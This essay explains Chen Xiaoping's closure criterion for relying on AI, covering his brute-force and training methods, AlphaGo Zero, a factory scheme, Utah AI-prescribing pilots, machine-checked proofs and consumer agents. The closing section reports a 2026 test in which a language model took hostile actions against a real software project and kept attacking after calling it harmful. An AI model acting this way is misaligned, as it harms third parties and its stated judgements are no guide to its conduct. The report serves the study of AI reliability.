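# Chen Xiaoping's closure criterion for the safe and reliable use of AI

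## Chen Xiaoping's claim and the work behind it

The closure criterion (封闭性准则) is Chen Xiaoping's claim that people can safely rely on existing AI techniques only in closed settings. Chen (陈小平) directs the Robotics Laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. A setting is closed when developers can capture in advance everything that bears on the task, either in a finite model or in representative data. Chen calls this property "closedness" in English. People can make some open settings closed by changing or narrowing the environment or the task.

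The board game Go is close to a closed setting. The board has 361 points, a player has at most 362 options on each move (the 361 points plus a pass), and nothing outside the board alters the rules. A robot sent to make tea in a stranger's kitchen, by contrast, may find a saucepan instead of a kettle, a toddler on the floor, or a cupboard door that opens only when kicked. Nobody can list all of these possibilities beforehand, and pictures of a million other kitchens may not cover them all.

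*大模型的逻辑增强与人工智能驱动的行业创新* (Chen, 2024), an article on large language models in manufacturing, explains that even in Go, a program cannot fully know its opponent, so it cannot tell how likely each reply is. The designers of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the game by playing against itself, avoided this problem by rating moves with an estimated average win rate that does not depend on who the opponent is. Chen calls this the first successful example of closing a setting. Closure therefore depends partly on how people describe a task, not only on where the task happens.

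Chen's claim is about AI at its present stage of development. He argues that nobody can guarantee a system's reliability in an open setting, even if it does well there for months. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Chen (2021) also infers from this claim that the "remarkable capabilities" of existing AI do not come entirely from autonomous learning. The English abstract doesn't include his reasoning, but AlphaGo Zero may illustrate it. The program learned from its own games, but only after people had recast Go in a form where such learning could succeed.

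### Brute force and training

Chen sorts AI techniques into two families. In the brute-force method (强力法), people write an explicit model of the task, and a program searches or reasons over it. For example, a robot in the hall may have to fetch a cup from the kitchen. The model lists the facts that can hold (the door is shut, the cup is on the table), the actions the robot can take, and what each action requires and changes. The program tries sequences of actions on the model until it finds one that ends with the cup in the hall. English-speaking computer scientists usually use "brute force" to mean trying every possibility in turn, but Chen uses it more widely, for formal reasoning, knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) and automated planning. More surprisingly, he also includes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model first looks up documents related to the question.

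Instead of writing such a model, developers using the training method (训练法) start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. An algorithm adjusts these numbers until the network's output fits a prepared set of examples, the training data. Large language models are built this way.

Chen illustrates the principle with a corpus of two sentences. "I want to go online, please open the browser" has a probability of 0.6, and "I want to listen to songs, please open the speaker" has 0.4. (Chinese uses the same verb for opening a browser and turning on a speaker.) "Want" always follows "I", so the link between them has strength 1, while "I" links to "go online" with strength 0.6 and to "listen to songs" with 0.4. Given the second sentence as far as "open", the model predicts "speaker" and is always right, because nothing else follows that prefix in the corpus.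 Chen does not take the example further, but a user who likes to listen to songs in the browser would get the wrong answer, and nothing in the model could reveal the mistake.

In Chen's account, the brute-force method is explainable and logically reliable, and the training method is at present neither. By his standard, which comes from computer science, a program is logically reliable on a task only if its operations on that task are always correct, so a model that is right 99 times in 100 fails. He also notes that logical reasoning sometimes reaches no conclusion, whereas a large language model can always produce a reply, which is suitable for chat but not for a factory.

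Both families need closure, but for different reasons. A planner's conclusions hold only if its model is true of the world. If nobody has entered the fact that kitchen doors can be locked, even a flawless search can return a useless plan. Chen argues that training needs closure because an open setting, which for him includes natural language, can never supply enough data.

### Robots for settings that are not closed

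Much of Chen's own engineering dealt with places that are far from closed. His USTC staff profile, *陈小平*, lists 12 world titles at RoboCup, an international robot competition best known for robot football, and awards for best autonomous robot and general robot skills at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He chaired RoboCup in 2008 and 2015. His two best-known robots are KeJia (可佳), a wheeled service robot, and JiaJia (佳佳), a humanoid that looks like a woman and was built to interact with people. *Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots* (2020) cites one paper whose title names KeJia as the 2014 champion of RoboCup@Home, the competition's league for household robots, and another on KeJia as a guide in a shopping mall.

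These robots rely partly on what Chen calls "open knowledge", which is knowledge that their programmers did not write for the task at hand. The KeJia team demonstrated this in *Understanding User Instructions by Utilizing Open Knowledge for Service Robots* (2016). A user told KeJia to "clean up toys". The robot had no specification of "clean up", so it extracted the subtasks from OMICS, a collection of common-sense knowledge about indoor life. It could carry out one of them, picking things up, directly. In a second scene, the user gave no instruction and only mentioned having a headache. The team compared the problem to a RoboCup test in which referees generate spoken requests at random during the competition, so that no one can prepare for the exact wording. The two staged scenes show that the technique can work, but not how often it does, which is the question the closure criterion is about.

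KeJia combined this outside knowledge with brute-force methods. According to *Semantic Task Planning for Service Robots in Open World* (2020), it represented knowledge learned through language processing and passed problems to a symbolic planner, and a later extension let it acquire task knowledge by talking with the user and sensing its surroundings. The same paper notes that planning methods for open worlds often need to "find a way to close the world". This is close to Chen's remedy, but a planner can close the world in software, by treating what it knows as complete, without changing the kitchen itself.

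The other part of the approach is the Rong-Cha principle (融差性), whose characters suggest accommodating (融) differences or errors (差). USTC's profile of Chen and the Berggruen Institute's short biography, *Xiaoping Chen*, both name it alongside open knowledge as the basis of the work on KeJia and JiaJia, but neither defines it. Two of the papers that Chen's profile lists as representative give some hint of its meaning. One is about controlling a soft robotic arm without a model of the arm, and the other is about a gripping hand with fewer motors than joints. Hardware like this can give way a little, so small errors do no harm and nobody has to predict each of them. If that is what the principle covers, Chen was trying to build robots for places where no complete model exists, the same places where he later warned, through his criterion, against relying on existing AI.

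Chen may have learned the criterion from his experience with KeJia, but this is a guess. He does not say so in the 2021 abstract or the 2024 article. In the 2024 article, he argues from how the two families of methods work, uses AlphaGo Zero as his model case, and does not mention KeJia.

### The articles

Chen published most of his writing on closure between 2019 and 2021, and nearly all of it also discusses ethics. In 2019 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up an ethics committee headed by Chen. That December a magazine article set out his "panoramic dynamic view" of AI ethics (人工智能伦理全景动态观).

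The main statement of the criterion, 人工智能中的封闭性和强封闭性 ("Closedness and strong closedness in artificial intelligence"), followed in the first issue of *智能系统学报* for 2020 (pages 114–120). Its subtitle lists the limits of what existing results can do, the conditions for applying them and the ethical risks. Strong closure (强封闭性) adds practical conditions to closure, such as that errors are not fatal. In September 2020 Chen published an article in the philosophy journal *哲学研究* on the goals, tasks and paths of building an ethics for AI. The 2021 paper also cites two other pieces, one from 2019 (issue 4, pages 605–610) and one from early 2020 (issue 1, pages 34–42).

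USTC's *专家推荐*, a reading list on AI ethics, recommends the September 2020 article, the 2021 paper in the journal *科学与社会*, and a 2021 interview with Chen about "Gong-Yi innovation". It also recommends the textbook 人工智能伦理导引 ("A guide to the ethics of artificial intelligence"), which USTC's press published in 2021 and which Chen cites for the criterion in later work. From 2023 on, Chen applied the same ideas to large language models.

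### Where the ethical problems come from

Chen presents the criterion in the first half of the 2021 paper. The second half is about why AI keeps causing ethical problems, which Chen attributes to the way companies innovate as well as to technology.

Chen had begun this work in an article of December 2019, which Hou Naizhen (侯乃禎, 2022) summarises in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of Chinese research on AI ethics. Chen saw no firm evidence that AI might come to rule over people in the near term and dismissed the idea, but he thought humanity should address the long-term risk through scientific research, not speculation. He took the misuse of immature technology more seriously, giving privacy, safety and fairness as examples. He wrote that scientists, companies and regulators did not yet understand these problems well and that suitable norms did not exist. He was fairly relaxed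 about automation's effect on jobs, arguing that much routine work goes against human nature, that employers struggle to find people to do it, and that automating it is unavoidable.

By 2021 Chen was tracing widely discussed problems such as user privacy to three causes. One, which he had already identified in 2019, is that codes of practice lag behind the technology. He had also said in 2019 that only further development could solve the problems of a young industry, and that slowing the industry down would just postpone the solution. This does not follow from the lag alone, since one could equally hold a product back until the norms are in place. It is also in some tension with the closure criterion, which in practice requires a company to keep existing AI out of some settings until someone has closed them.

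Another cause is what Chen calls "ethical non-closedness" in the traditional way of designing products. The abstract does not define the phrase, but it probably extends the idea of closure from engineering to values. On this reading, a designer works from a list of requirements that covers what the product must do but leaves out its effects on privacy or dignity. A system could then meet the technical criterion for closure without being ethically closed. For example, even if a face-recognition gate never misidentifies anyone in a fixed group of employees, there is still the question of whether the employer should record when each of them comes and goes. The paper's reference list supports this reading, as it includes an article by Noëmi Manders-Huits on the difficulty of building moral values into design.

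Chen's remaining cause is that people are poor at predicting long-term effects. People's reactions to the robot JiaJia illustrate this, since a design team could hardly have planned for them, though Chen's abstract does not use JiaJia for this purpose. Hou reports from a 2020 newspaper article that people in trials clearly felt the robot was neither a person nor a thing. Chen took this as a sign that a third kind of entity might be emerging. In the September 2020 article, he added that people usually do not care whether a robot's emotions are real. He left open whether society should accept this attitude or try to correct it.

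### Gong-Yi innovation

Chen sees a deeper cause behind these, which he calls Schumpeter's innovation. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist, described innovation as the work of entrepreneurs who bring new combinations of products and methods to market in the hope of profit. Chen argues that this model has built-in limits, which give rise to many ethical risks and keep AI from being applied to major social problems. His alternative is Gong-Yi innovation (公义创新). Drawing on the September 2020 article, Hou explains that traditional innovation considers only economic benefit, while Gong-Yi innovation weighs economic and social benefit together and makes room for different cultural traditions. According to the Berggruen Institute, where Chen was a fellow in 2021–2022, he drew the term from the Dao of Daoism, the Confucian virtue of *ren* (humaneness) and the Greek idea of justice.

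Profit drives Schumpeter's entrepreneurs, and the hard part is finding what would drive the alternative. Chen says that innovation is already moving in the new direction and proposes ways to build what he calls its "dynamic mechanism". He cites a Stanford dissertation on software projects managed by their volunteer communities, which may be the sort of precedent he has in mind. Open-source software shows that people will build large and useful things without selling them, but it is weaker evidence for anything that needs buildings, machines and paid staff.

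Care of the aged, Chen's main example, needs all of these. He offers a solution to its difficulties to show the "tremendous potential and effectiveness" of Gong-Yi innovation, but a proposal can only make the potential plausible, and establishing effectiveness would require a trial. The example is also demanding by the standard of the paper's first half, because an old person's flat is much like the stranger's kitchen, except that the person in it may be frail and a mistake may be fatal. Under the closure criterion, someone would have to refit the flat, narrow the robot's duties to a few that developers can fully specify, or leave the work to human carers. Refitting homes for people with small pensions is not an obvious way to make money. The example therefore connects the two halves of the argument, since the criterion identifies what has to change before existing AI is dependable and the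 theory of innovation concerns who would pay for the change.

Chen makes a similar connection for industry in the 2024 article, writing that closing a manufacturing setting usually means altering equipment, process flows and the organisation of production, as well as the language engineers use to describe the work. He counts this as innovation in its own right and thinks traditional industries have not invested in it because they were used to adopting new technology through many small improvements.

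## How to judge whether a setting is closed, and how to close it

In the abstract of the 2021 paper, Chen writes that "the application scenarios should be closed" but lists no conditions for closure. His formal definition is in the 2020 article on closedness and strong closedness. In the more practical 2024 article, he describes how to build an AI system for a branch of manufacturing, and several of his steps can serve as a test of closure. He wrote them as instructions for engineers, so they may not match the 2020 definition exactly.

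### Conditions for the brute-force method

The following example, which is not Chen's, illustrates the steps. A workshop coats metal brackets with powder paint and bakes them in an oven. Too little heat leaves the paint soft, and too much weakens the metal. The owner wants a program to choose the baking cycle for each batch.

Chen starts with the language people use to describe the work, which has to be "logically well-formed" (逻辑良形), like formulas in logic and mathematics. Everyday speech usually isn't, because speakers leave out whatever a listener can supply. Chen illustrates this with a puzzle that the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave to a large language model in June 2024. A farmer wants to cross a river with two chickens, and the boat holds one person and two animals. How many crossings does the farmer need? The model answered five, although one is enough. Chen attributes the mistake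 to the wording, which leaves out that a farmer is a person and a chicken is an animal. The model may instead have been recalling the older puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, so its mistake is weak evidence for Chen's explanation. Still, a planner that works only from stated facts would get stuck on the omission. In the workshop, "the thin brackets in matt black" fails Chen's condition, while "alloy 2, 3 millimetres, powder 5" passes if everyone uses the codes the same way.

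Describing the work in this language must also remove all uncertainty. If the paint cures badly on damp days and the codes leave out humidity, the same description covers both a good batch and a ruined one, and no amount of reasoning can tell them apart. This condition rules out any setting where the description omits something that affects the result.

The knowledge base, the stock of facts and rules that the program reasons from, must then be enough to settle every question that can be expressed in the language. In Chen's notation, for any condition c and any goal g, it must be possible to decide whether c ⊃ g holds, meaning that if c is true, so is g. Four alloys, three thicknesses and five powders make 60 kinds of batch. With four baking cycles, there are 240 questions of the form "will this cycle cure this batch without weakening the metal?", and an engineer could answer them all. A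 knowledge base that leaves any of these questions unsettled fails the requirement. The requirement also limits how much the language can express. The logician Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide every statement about adding and multiplying whole numbers, so a workshop language that could express all of arithmetic would fail.

Finally, the program's conclusions have to be true of the workshop. A knowledge base can be complete and consistent but wrong, for example if the oven's thermometer was reading ten degrees low when the engineer filled in the answers. Engineers can't find such an error by logic, so Chen has them collect representative data from the domain and check the conclusions against them. The brute-force method therefore also needs representative data, though it uses them for checking rather than learning.

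### The condition for training, and the example of Go

In the 2024 article, Chen's argument about the training method depends on whether the setting can supply enough data. "Enough" cannot mean a record of every possible case, as AlphaGo Zero shows. The program played about 29 million games against itself, which at roughly 200 moves a game makes some 6 billion positions. Each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, so the number of conceivable arrangements has 173 digits, although the rules exclude most of them. The program also could not search every line of play. It simulated 1,600 continuations before each move, but there are about 130,000 ways to play the first two moves alone.

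Such a tiny sample was enough because Go has exact rules and exact scoring. The rules determine the next position after each move and the winner at the end of the game. A computer can therefore produce as many games as it has time for and label every position with the eventual result, without asking anyone. Practice games also follow the same rules as real ones, so any kind of event that can happen in a real game can also happen in practice.

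Exact rules did not make Go closed by themselves, however, because the opponent's replies were still unknown. Chen explains the difficulty with a formula from decision-theoretic planning, which he counts as a brute-force technique:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here Q is the value of making move a in position s, and R is any immediate reward. T is the probability that the move leads to position s′, V is the value of that position, and γ discounts later results. The sum covers every position that could follow. In Go, T depends on the opponent. Suppose a player can make a quiet move that gives a 50% chance of winning regardless of the opponent, or set a trap that gives a 90% chance if the opponent misses it and 30% if the opponent sees it. Against a beginner who misses four traps in five, the trap is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Against an expert who misses one in ten,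 it is worth 0.36. The program therefore cannot calculate which move is better without information about the opponent.

AlphaGo Zero used a different definition:

Q(s, a) = Σ V(s′) / N(s, a)

The sum now covers the positions the program reached in its own simulations after trying move a, and N is the number of those simulations. If the simulated opponent sees the trap eight times in ten, the trap move's value is (8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.42, and the program chooses the quiet move.

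Chen writes that this average win rate has nothing to do with the opponent. It might be more accurate to say that it does not depend on who the actual opponent is, since the program plays the other side itself and searches for strong replies. Replacing the actual opponent in this way is safe in Go because one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole board. A move that holds up against the best reply also holds up against a worse one. The program may miss a quick win against a beginner, but it does not need information about its opponent's skill. Few tasks outside games are like this, and a household robot that prepared for the worst possible kitchen would probably never finish a simple task.

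Besides the new definition of Q, AlphaGo Zero's developers gave it the rules, the scoring and the search procedure, although they called their 2017 paper in *Nature* "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge". Chen still credits the program with overturning human knowledge of Go and producing new knowledge. Whether he is right to conclude that AI's abilities do not come wholly from autonomous learning depends on how strictly one uses "autonomous". He is right if it means that the learner needs nothing from anyone else, but by that standard a child who reads the rules of chess and then practises alone is not learning autonomously either.

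### Closing an open setting

The designers of AlphaGo Zero could close Go by changing only the mathematics, because nothing else about the game needed to change. In a workshop, engineers usually have to change the workshop itself as well. Chen's procedure begins with choosing a part of an industry that is fairly independent of the rest, which he calls the domain, rather than trying to close the whole industry. In the painting example, the domain could be the choice of baking cycle, leaving prices, deliveries and unusual orders to people.

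Engineers can then limit what may enter the domain. The workshop could buy only the five listed powders and turn away brackets made of any other alloy. It would lose some business, but the list of 60 kinds of batch would stay complete.

Other changes are to the environment. To deal with damp weather, the workshop could install a dehumidifier so that humidity no longer varies. It could instead change the description, by installing a sensor and adding humidity to the codes. The sensor may be cheaper, but every factor added to the language multiplies the number of questions that the knowledge base has to cover. With three levels of humidity, the engineer would have to deal with 720 questions instead of 240.

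Once the domain is closed, Chen uses a large language model only to translate users' requests into the standard language. A worker types a request in ordinary words, and the model turns it into a goal and a condition. A separate reasoning program, built by brute-force methods, checks that these are compatible with the knowledge base and decides whether the goal follows. Beforehand, engineers use automated proof tools to confirm that the program's reasoning never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and they compare its conclusions with data from the domain. Whenever someone uses the system, an engineer who knows both the trade and the software confirms that the model's translation matches what the user meant.

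Chen acknowledges that this last step is a weak point, since both models and people make mistakes. A worker might describe a bracket in a new alloy as "the usual aluminium", the model might write "alloy 2", and a busy engineer might approve it. The reasoning program would then draw a valid conclusion about the wrong metal. Chen therefore claims only that the system "basically" (基本) meets his requirements. A device that tests the metal at the door would catch this mistake, so controlling the inputs physically may protect the system better than asking someone to check a written description. Chen argues for the scheme from its design and reports no factory trial, so its cost and error rate in practice are unknown.

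### Strong closure

Mistakes can still happen in a closed domain, so it makes sense to ask how serious they would be. Closure alone does not depend on the severity of mistakes, but strong closure also requires that errors are not fatal.

A badly baked bracket from the workshop is a nuisance in a bookshelf but could kill someone in a child's car seat. With the same oven, codes and program, the workshop would meet the condition on errors when making brackets for bookshelves but not for car seats. It could meet the condition for both by testing the strength of every bracket before sale, because a mistake would then usually waste only some metal. A company can therefore get closer to strong closure by adding safeguards after the AI has done its work, as well as by improving the AI or the description it works from.

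Chen treats mild consequences only as an extra condition on top of closure, which is odd. A spam filter works on natural language, which Chen regards as open, and new kinds of spam appear all the time. People rely on spam filters anyway, because finding a lost message in the junk folder takes a minute. The errors do little harm, and this seems to make up for the lack of closure. Chen could extend the allowance he makes for chat to other uses where errors do little harm, but the criterion would then have to be about the consequences of mistakes from the start.

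### How anyone could know that data are representative

The rules of Go guarantee that practice games resemble real ones, and the workshop's staff can bake a few brackets of each of the 60 kinds. Most settings where developers might use the training method offer neither advantage, so developers have to work from a sample.

Chen writes that specialised industries often need answers to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If a system handles about 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a mistake, its developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a thousand, because a system with that error rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 3,000 right. This holds only if future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. If a supplier changes the recipe of a powder, for example, 3,000 successes with the old powder don't establish the error rate with the new one.

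More testing can't remove this assumption, since every test uses cases from the past. Developers can discover that a sample was unrepresentative when a case turns up that it didn't cover, but they can't use data to rule out such cases in the future. Control over the setting can justify the assumption. If the workshop checks each delivery of powder against a fixed standard, it has a reason to expect next year's batches to resemble this year's. Closing a setting can therefore improve the data and also give developers grounds to trust the data they have. A deployer who asks whether a setting is closed should look at contracts, locks and inspections as well as the training set.

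### Sufficient, necessary or true by definition

For Chen, closure makes reliability possible but does not guarantee it. He says only that the main difficulty of combining language models with brute-force methods can be overcome in closed settings. After closing the domain, he still carries out two rounds of verification. A developer can also train a network badly on excellent data.

Chen treats closure as necessary only for a guarantee. Whether someone should use a system without one depends on what they need. A hospital choosing a drug-dosing program might reasonably insist on a guarantee. A shop predicting next week's ice-cream sales can make do with a good record, even though it can't control the weather or its customers' changing tastes. The claim that existing AI can be relied on only in closed settings is therefore too strong, unless "relied on" means relied on with a guarantee.

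That reading raises a different problem, because it would make the criterion true by definition. If a guarantee means a proof from a complete description of the setting, there can be no guarantee without a complete description. In practice, it could also become impossible for any result to count against the criterion. Defenders of the criterion could explain any failure by saying that the setting had not really been closed, and any success in an open setting by saying that it had not been guaranteed.

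Chen probably means the claim to be more than a truth by definition, because he limits it to AI at its present stage of development, and a truth by definition would not need that limit. For the claim to be more than that, people have to judge closure and reliability separately. They would decide whether a setting is closed before deployment, by looking at its description, its inputs and the controls on them, and then measure how often the system goes wrong. The conditions for the brute-force method suit this approach, since an engineer can find a gap in a knowledge base without running the program on a real batch. The condition for training is riskier, since developers may be tempted to call their data representative because the network did well.

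If the two judgements are kept separate, the criterion can be tested, because systems in settings that independent engineers have judged closed should reach a standard such as 99.9% far more often than systems in settings judged open. If existing AI met that standard for years in many open settings, Chen could still say that nobody had guaranteed its reliability, but companies would have much less reason to pay for closing their factories before using AI.

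## Applying the criterion to generative models and agents

When Chen published the criterion in 2020, most AI systems did one job each, and a developer could at least try to describe the job in advance. A large language model accepts almost any typed request, and an agent also acts on it, for example by sending an email or placing an order. Nobody can list all these requests beforehand, so the criterion seems to rule out relying on general-purpose models, or at least on their unchecked answers.

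### Chen's writing on large models

In his 2024 article on manufacturing, Chen keeps the criterion, citing his 2020 article and his textbook for it, and applies it to language models. He argues that because natural language is open, more training alone cannot teach a model to reason logically.

By then he also had a theory of how the models work, which he first published in 2023 and calls the pan-LC theory (类LC理论). It consists of three axioms about C, the strength of the association between pieces of text. Under the first, C always lies between 0 and 1. Under the second, if every word in a context is linked to a candidate word c at least as strongly as to a rival b, then so is the context as a whole:

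if C(aᵢ, b | a₁…aₙ) ≤ C(aᵢ, c | a₁…aₙ) for every i, then C(a₁…aₙ, b) ≤ C(a₁…aₙ, c)

The third axiom, which can differ between applications, is that the model outputs the word with the highest score, C. Chen writes that such a model can provably answer any question. This follows because some word always has the highest score, but the axioms do not require the answer to be true.

Chen then compares the models with three standard axioms from the logic of knowledge. Whatever a system knows must be true (Kp ⊃ p). If it knows something, it must know that it knows it (Kp ⊃ KKp), so that it never gives a different answer from the one it has. If it doesn't know something, it must know that it doesn't (¬Kp ⊃ K¬Kp) and not answer.

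Chen matches each axiom with a published test. In August 2023 Konstantine Arkoudas put 27 negation signs in front of a letter and asked a model how many there were. It answered 28. In February 2023 Qin and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many six-yuan toys a child could buy with 21 yuan plus another 15. ChatGPT answered five, then explained that 36 divided by 6 is six. Arkoudas also asked GPT-4 how many subsets of a set of eleven numbers add up to 37. There are none, since all eleven numbers are even, but GPT-4 offered sets that each either used only those numbers or added up to 37, not both.

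These tests are old, and the models of 2026 are far stronger. Chen had already answered the objection that more training would fix such faults by listing seven differences between a model's predictions and logical reasoning. For instance, a model learns a huge number of specific rules from data, while logicians write a few general ones by hand. He concluded that the two differ in kind, so no amount of data would turn one into the other.

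One step in his argument is weak, however. He says that a technique without logical reliability can't reach the 99.9% accuracy that specialised industries often need, because it introduces errors of its own. But a program that errs once in 10,000 answers would be unreliable by his definition and still make only a tenth of the errors that 99.9% accuracy allows.

Chen kept the criterion but seems to have become stricter about what it permits. He called AlphaGo Zero a success, and it used a trained network to judge positions. In the 2024 scheme, engineers close the domain, but the language model still only restates the user's request, and a brute-force program solves the problem. Chen no longer seems to think that closing the domain is enough to make a generative model's own answers trustworthy.

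### The forum of July 2026

Chen named four kinds of AI risk on 25 July 2026 in Beijing, at a forum on AI ethics and governance held during the annual meeting of the China Association for Science and Technology (China News Service, *人工智能安全风险凸显*, 2026). The first is to production safety, because generative AI is a black box, and combining it with agents that can act makes safety risks routine and responsibility unclear. The second is to public safety, if intelligent infrastructure fails or an emergency gets out of control. The third is to livelihoods, because an "AI productivity paradox" may widen social divisions. (Economists usually use "productivity paradox" to mean that a new technology spreads without raising measured output.) The fourth is that society's understanding of AI lags far behind the technology, which causes or worsens the other risks.

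As an immediate remedy, Chen proposed that each type of AI meet its own technical and operating requirements. For generative AI, these were huge amounts of labelled data and computing power, adaptation and compliance in each field of use, and human checking where necessary.

The July requirements look like a partial version of closing the setting, but this is an inference, since the published account does not mention closure. Adapting a model to one field resembles Chen's choice of a domain, and human checking resembles the engineer's confirmation in the 2024 scheme. Labelled data could supply the representative examples that the training method needs. But Chen did not ask anyone to change the setting or to write a complete description of it. A hospital could meet the July requirements by training a model on millions of labelled records, following every regulation and having a doctor sign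 each result. Its setting would still be open, because a patient could arrive with a condition that none of the records covered. Chen may have simplified his view for the occasion, and a few sentences in a news story are weak evidence that he has relaxed the criterion.

### An AI that prescribes for acne

A pilot in the US state of Utah has several of the features Chen asked for. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that writes first-time prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

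The output is closed. If the list had eight treatments, the AI would have nine possible answers, counting a refusal to prescribe, and a pharmacist could review them all in an afternoon. The law also limits the pilot. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relief from the usual rules lasts twelve months and covers Nolla's services "solely as outlined in the Proposal". The company can't use it to start treating eczema, even if the AI seems to handle skin conditions well.

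The range of possible patients, however, is open. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI evaluates symptoms without an in-person visit to a doctor. A patient may have rosacea, which can look much like acne, or a rash caused by another medicine. Another may be pregnant, in which case doctors usually avoid retinoids, a common class of acne cream. A questionnaire can include a question about pregnancy, but it can't cover everything, and people forget things or misread questions. In Chen's terms, the description of a case may leave out something that affects the result.

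A physician's approval makes up for some of this openness, since a doctor may recognise a case that the AI has misread. It helps less if the doctor sees only the information given to the AI. The checks also become lighter as the number of patients grows, although patient 501 is as unpredictable as patient 1. Nolla's record will be longer by then, but still not very long. If reviewers found no mistakes in 500 cases, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.6%, which is six times what Chen's industries accept. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing in those 500 cases.

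The pilot does better on the severity of errors. A patient given the wrong cream will usually lose a few weeks and have some sore skin. But the short list does not protect the patient if the spots are a sign of something more serious.

Two earlier Utah pilots show the opposite pattern. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes how Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, an average of fewer than seven patients per drug if each patient renews one. But the patients already have prescriptions, so there is much less uncertainty than with Nolla's AI.

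Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication, operates in a more closed setting than Nolla. Its AI accepts only stable patients with an existing treatment plan, and according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* it can't issue new prescriptions, adjust doses or handle controlled substances. But a mistake with a psychiatric drug can do much more harm than a mistake with an acne cream. Neither pilot would clearly meet strong closure, so the criterion gives regulators little help in deciding about them.

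Chen's concern about responsibility also applies in Utah. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says it is unclear whether Doctronic will be held responsible for mistakes the way a doctor who signs a prescription is. The courts haven't settled the matter, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. Nolla's agreement doesn't settle it either, since patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under any law that the agreement doesn't waive or modify.

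### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, AI has succeeded in a setting that fails Chen's conditions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had used the company's model Claude to find the proof, which was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

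Because of Church's theorem, number theory can't meet Chen's requirement that a program be able to settle every question. No one could have trained Claude on representative proofs of the Riemann hypothesis either, because none existed. Lean has the much smaller job of checking that each step follows by the permitted rules. That check was closed, although Claude's search was open, in that Claude could try anything and its mistakes only wasted time.

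Unlike in Chen's factory scheme, the model solves the problem and the brute-force program only checks its answer. Chen could accommodate this by amending the criterion slightly, so that people can also rely on an AI's answer when the check on it is closed, however the AI found it.

The proof is harder to reconcile with Chen's claim that language models lack mathematical ability and that training can't give it to them. A model that could not satisfy several constraints at once is unlikely to have helped produce 17 million lines that follow Lean's rules. The proof does not affect his other claim, that a model's unchecked answers are not always right.

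The amendment would also have limits, because Lean establishes only the formal statement, and people still have to confirm that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The translation step in Chen's scheme has the same weakness, which matters less for a famous conjecture that many experts can read than for a worker's request in a factory. Chen cites a 2024 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which a language model used reasoning programs to verify its answers. Accuracy was 99.6% on one simple set of problems and about 80% on several others.

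A closed check also doesn't guarantee an answer. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A success rate below one in ten is impressive in research mathematics but would be useless in a car's brakes. OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after the release because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean is good at catching, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Many practical tasks have no equivalent of Lean. For example, a patient has to use an acne cream for weeks before it becomes clear whether it was the right choice.

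### Agents in open settings

People already use agents in settings where almost nothing is closed. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any account a user connects. OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026 (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

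The number of people who use agents suggests that they are useful outside closed settings. Chen could reply that being able to do a task is different from doing it reliably. If an agent got each step of a job right 99% of the time, it would complete a 20-step job without a mistake about 82% of the time, which is useful if someone checks the result but risky otherwise. If 10 million people gave it one such job a day, about 1.8 million of those jobs would contain a mistake.

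Some mistakes would come from misunderstandings. Chen writes that people and language models have only a "weak consensus" (弱共识). They share the statistical links between words but not the meanings, so two people can interpret the same reply differently. He thinks this is why anyone can use a chatbot without training. Weak consensus does little harm in a chat, where the reader decides what to make of the reply, but an agent told to "cancel the Friday thing" has to act on one interpretation.

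An agent can also do harm without misunderstanding anything. In a test in July 2026, a model from Anthropic took hostile actions against a real software project, though no harm resulted. The UK AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Similarly, in the toy problem, ChatGPT could work out the right answer but gave a different one. The July test ran with some safeguards switched off, and newer models from the same company attacked less, so it does not show how often ordinary users will see such behaviour. It does show that a model's good answers to questions about a situation are poor evidence of how it will act in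 that situation.

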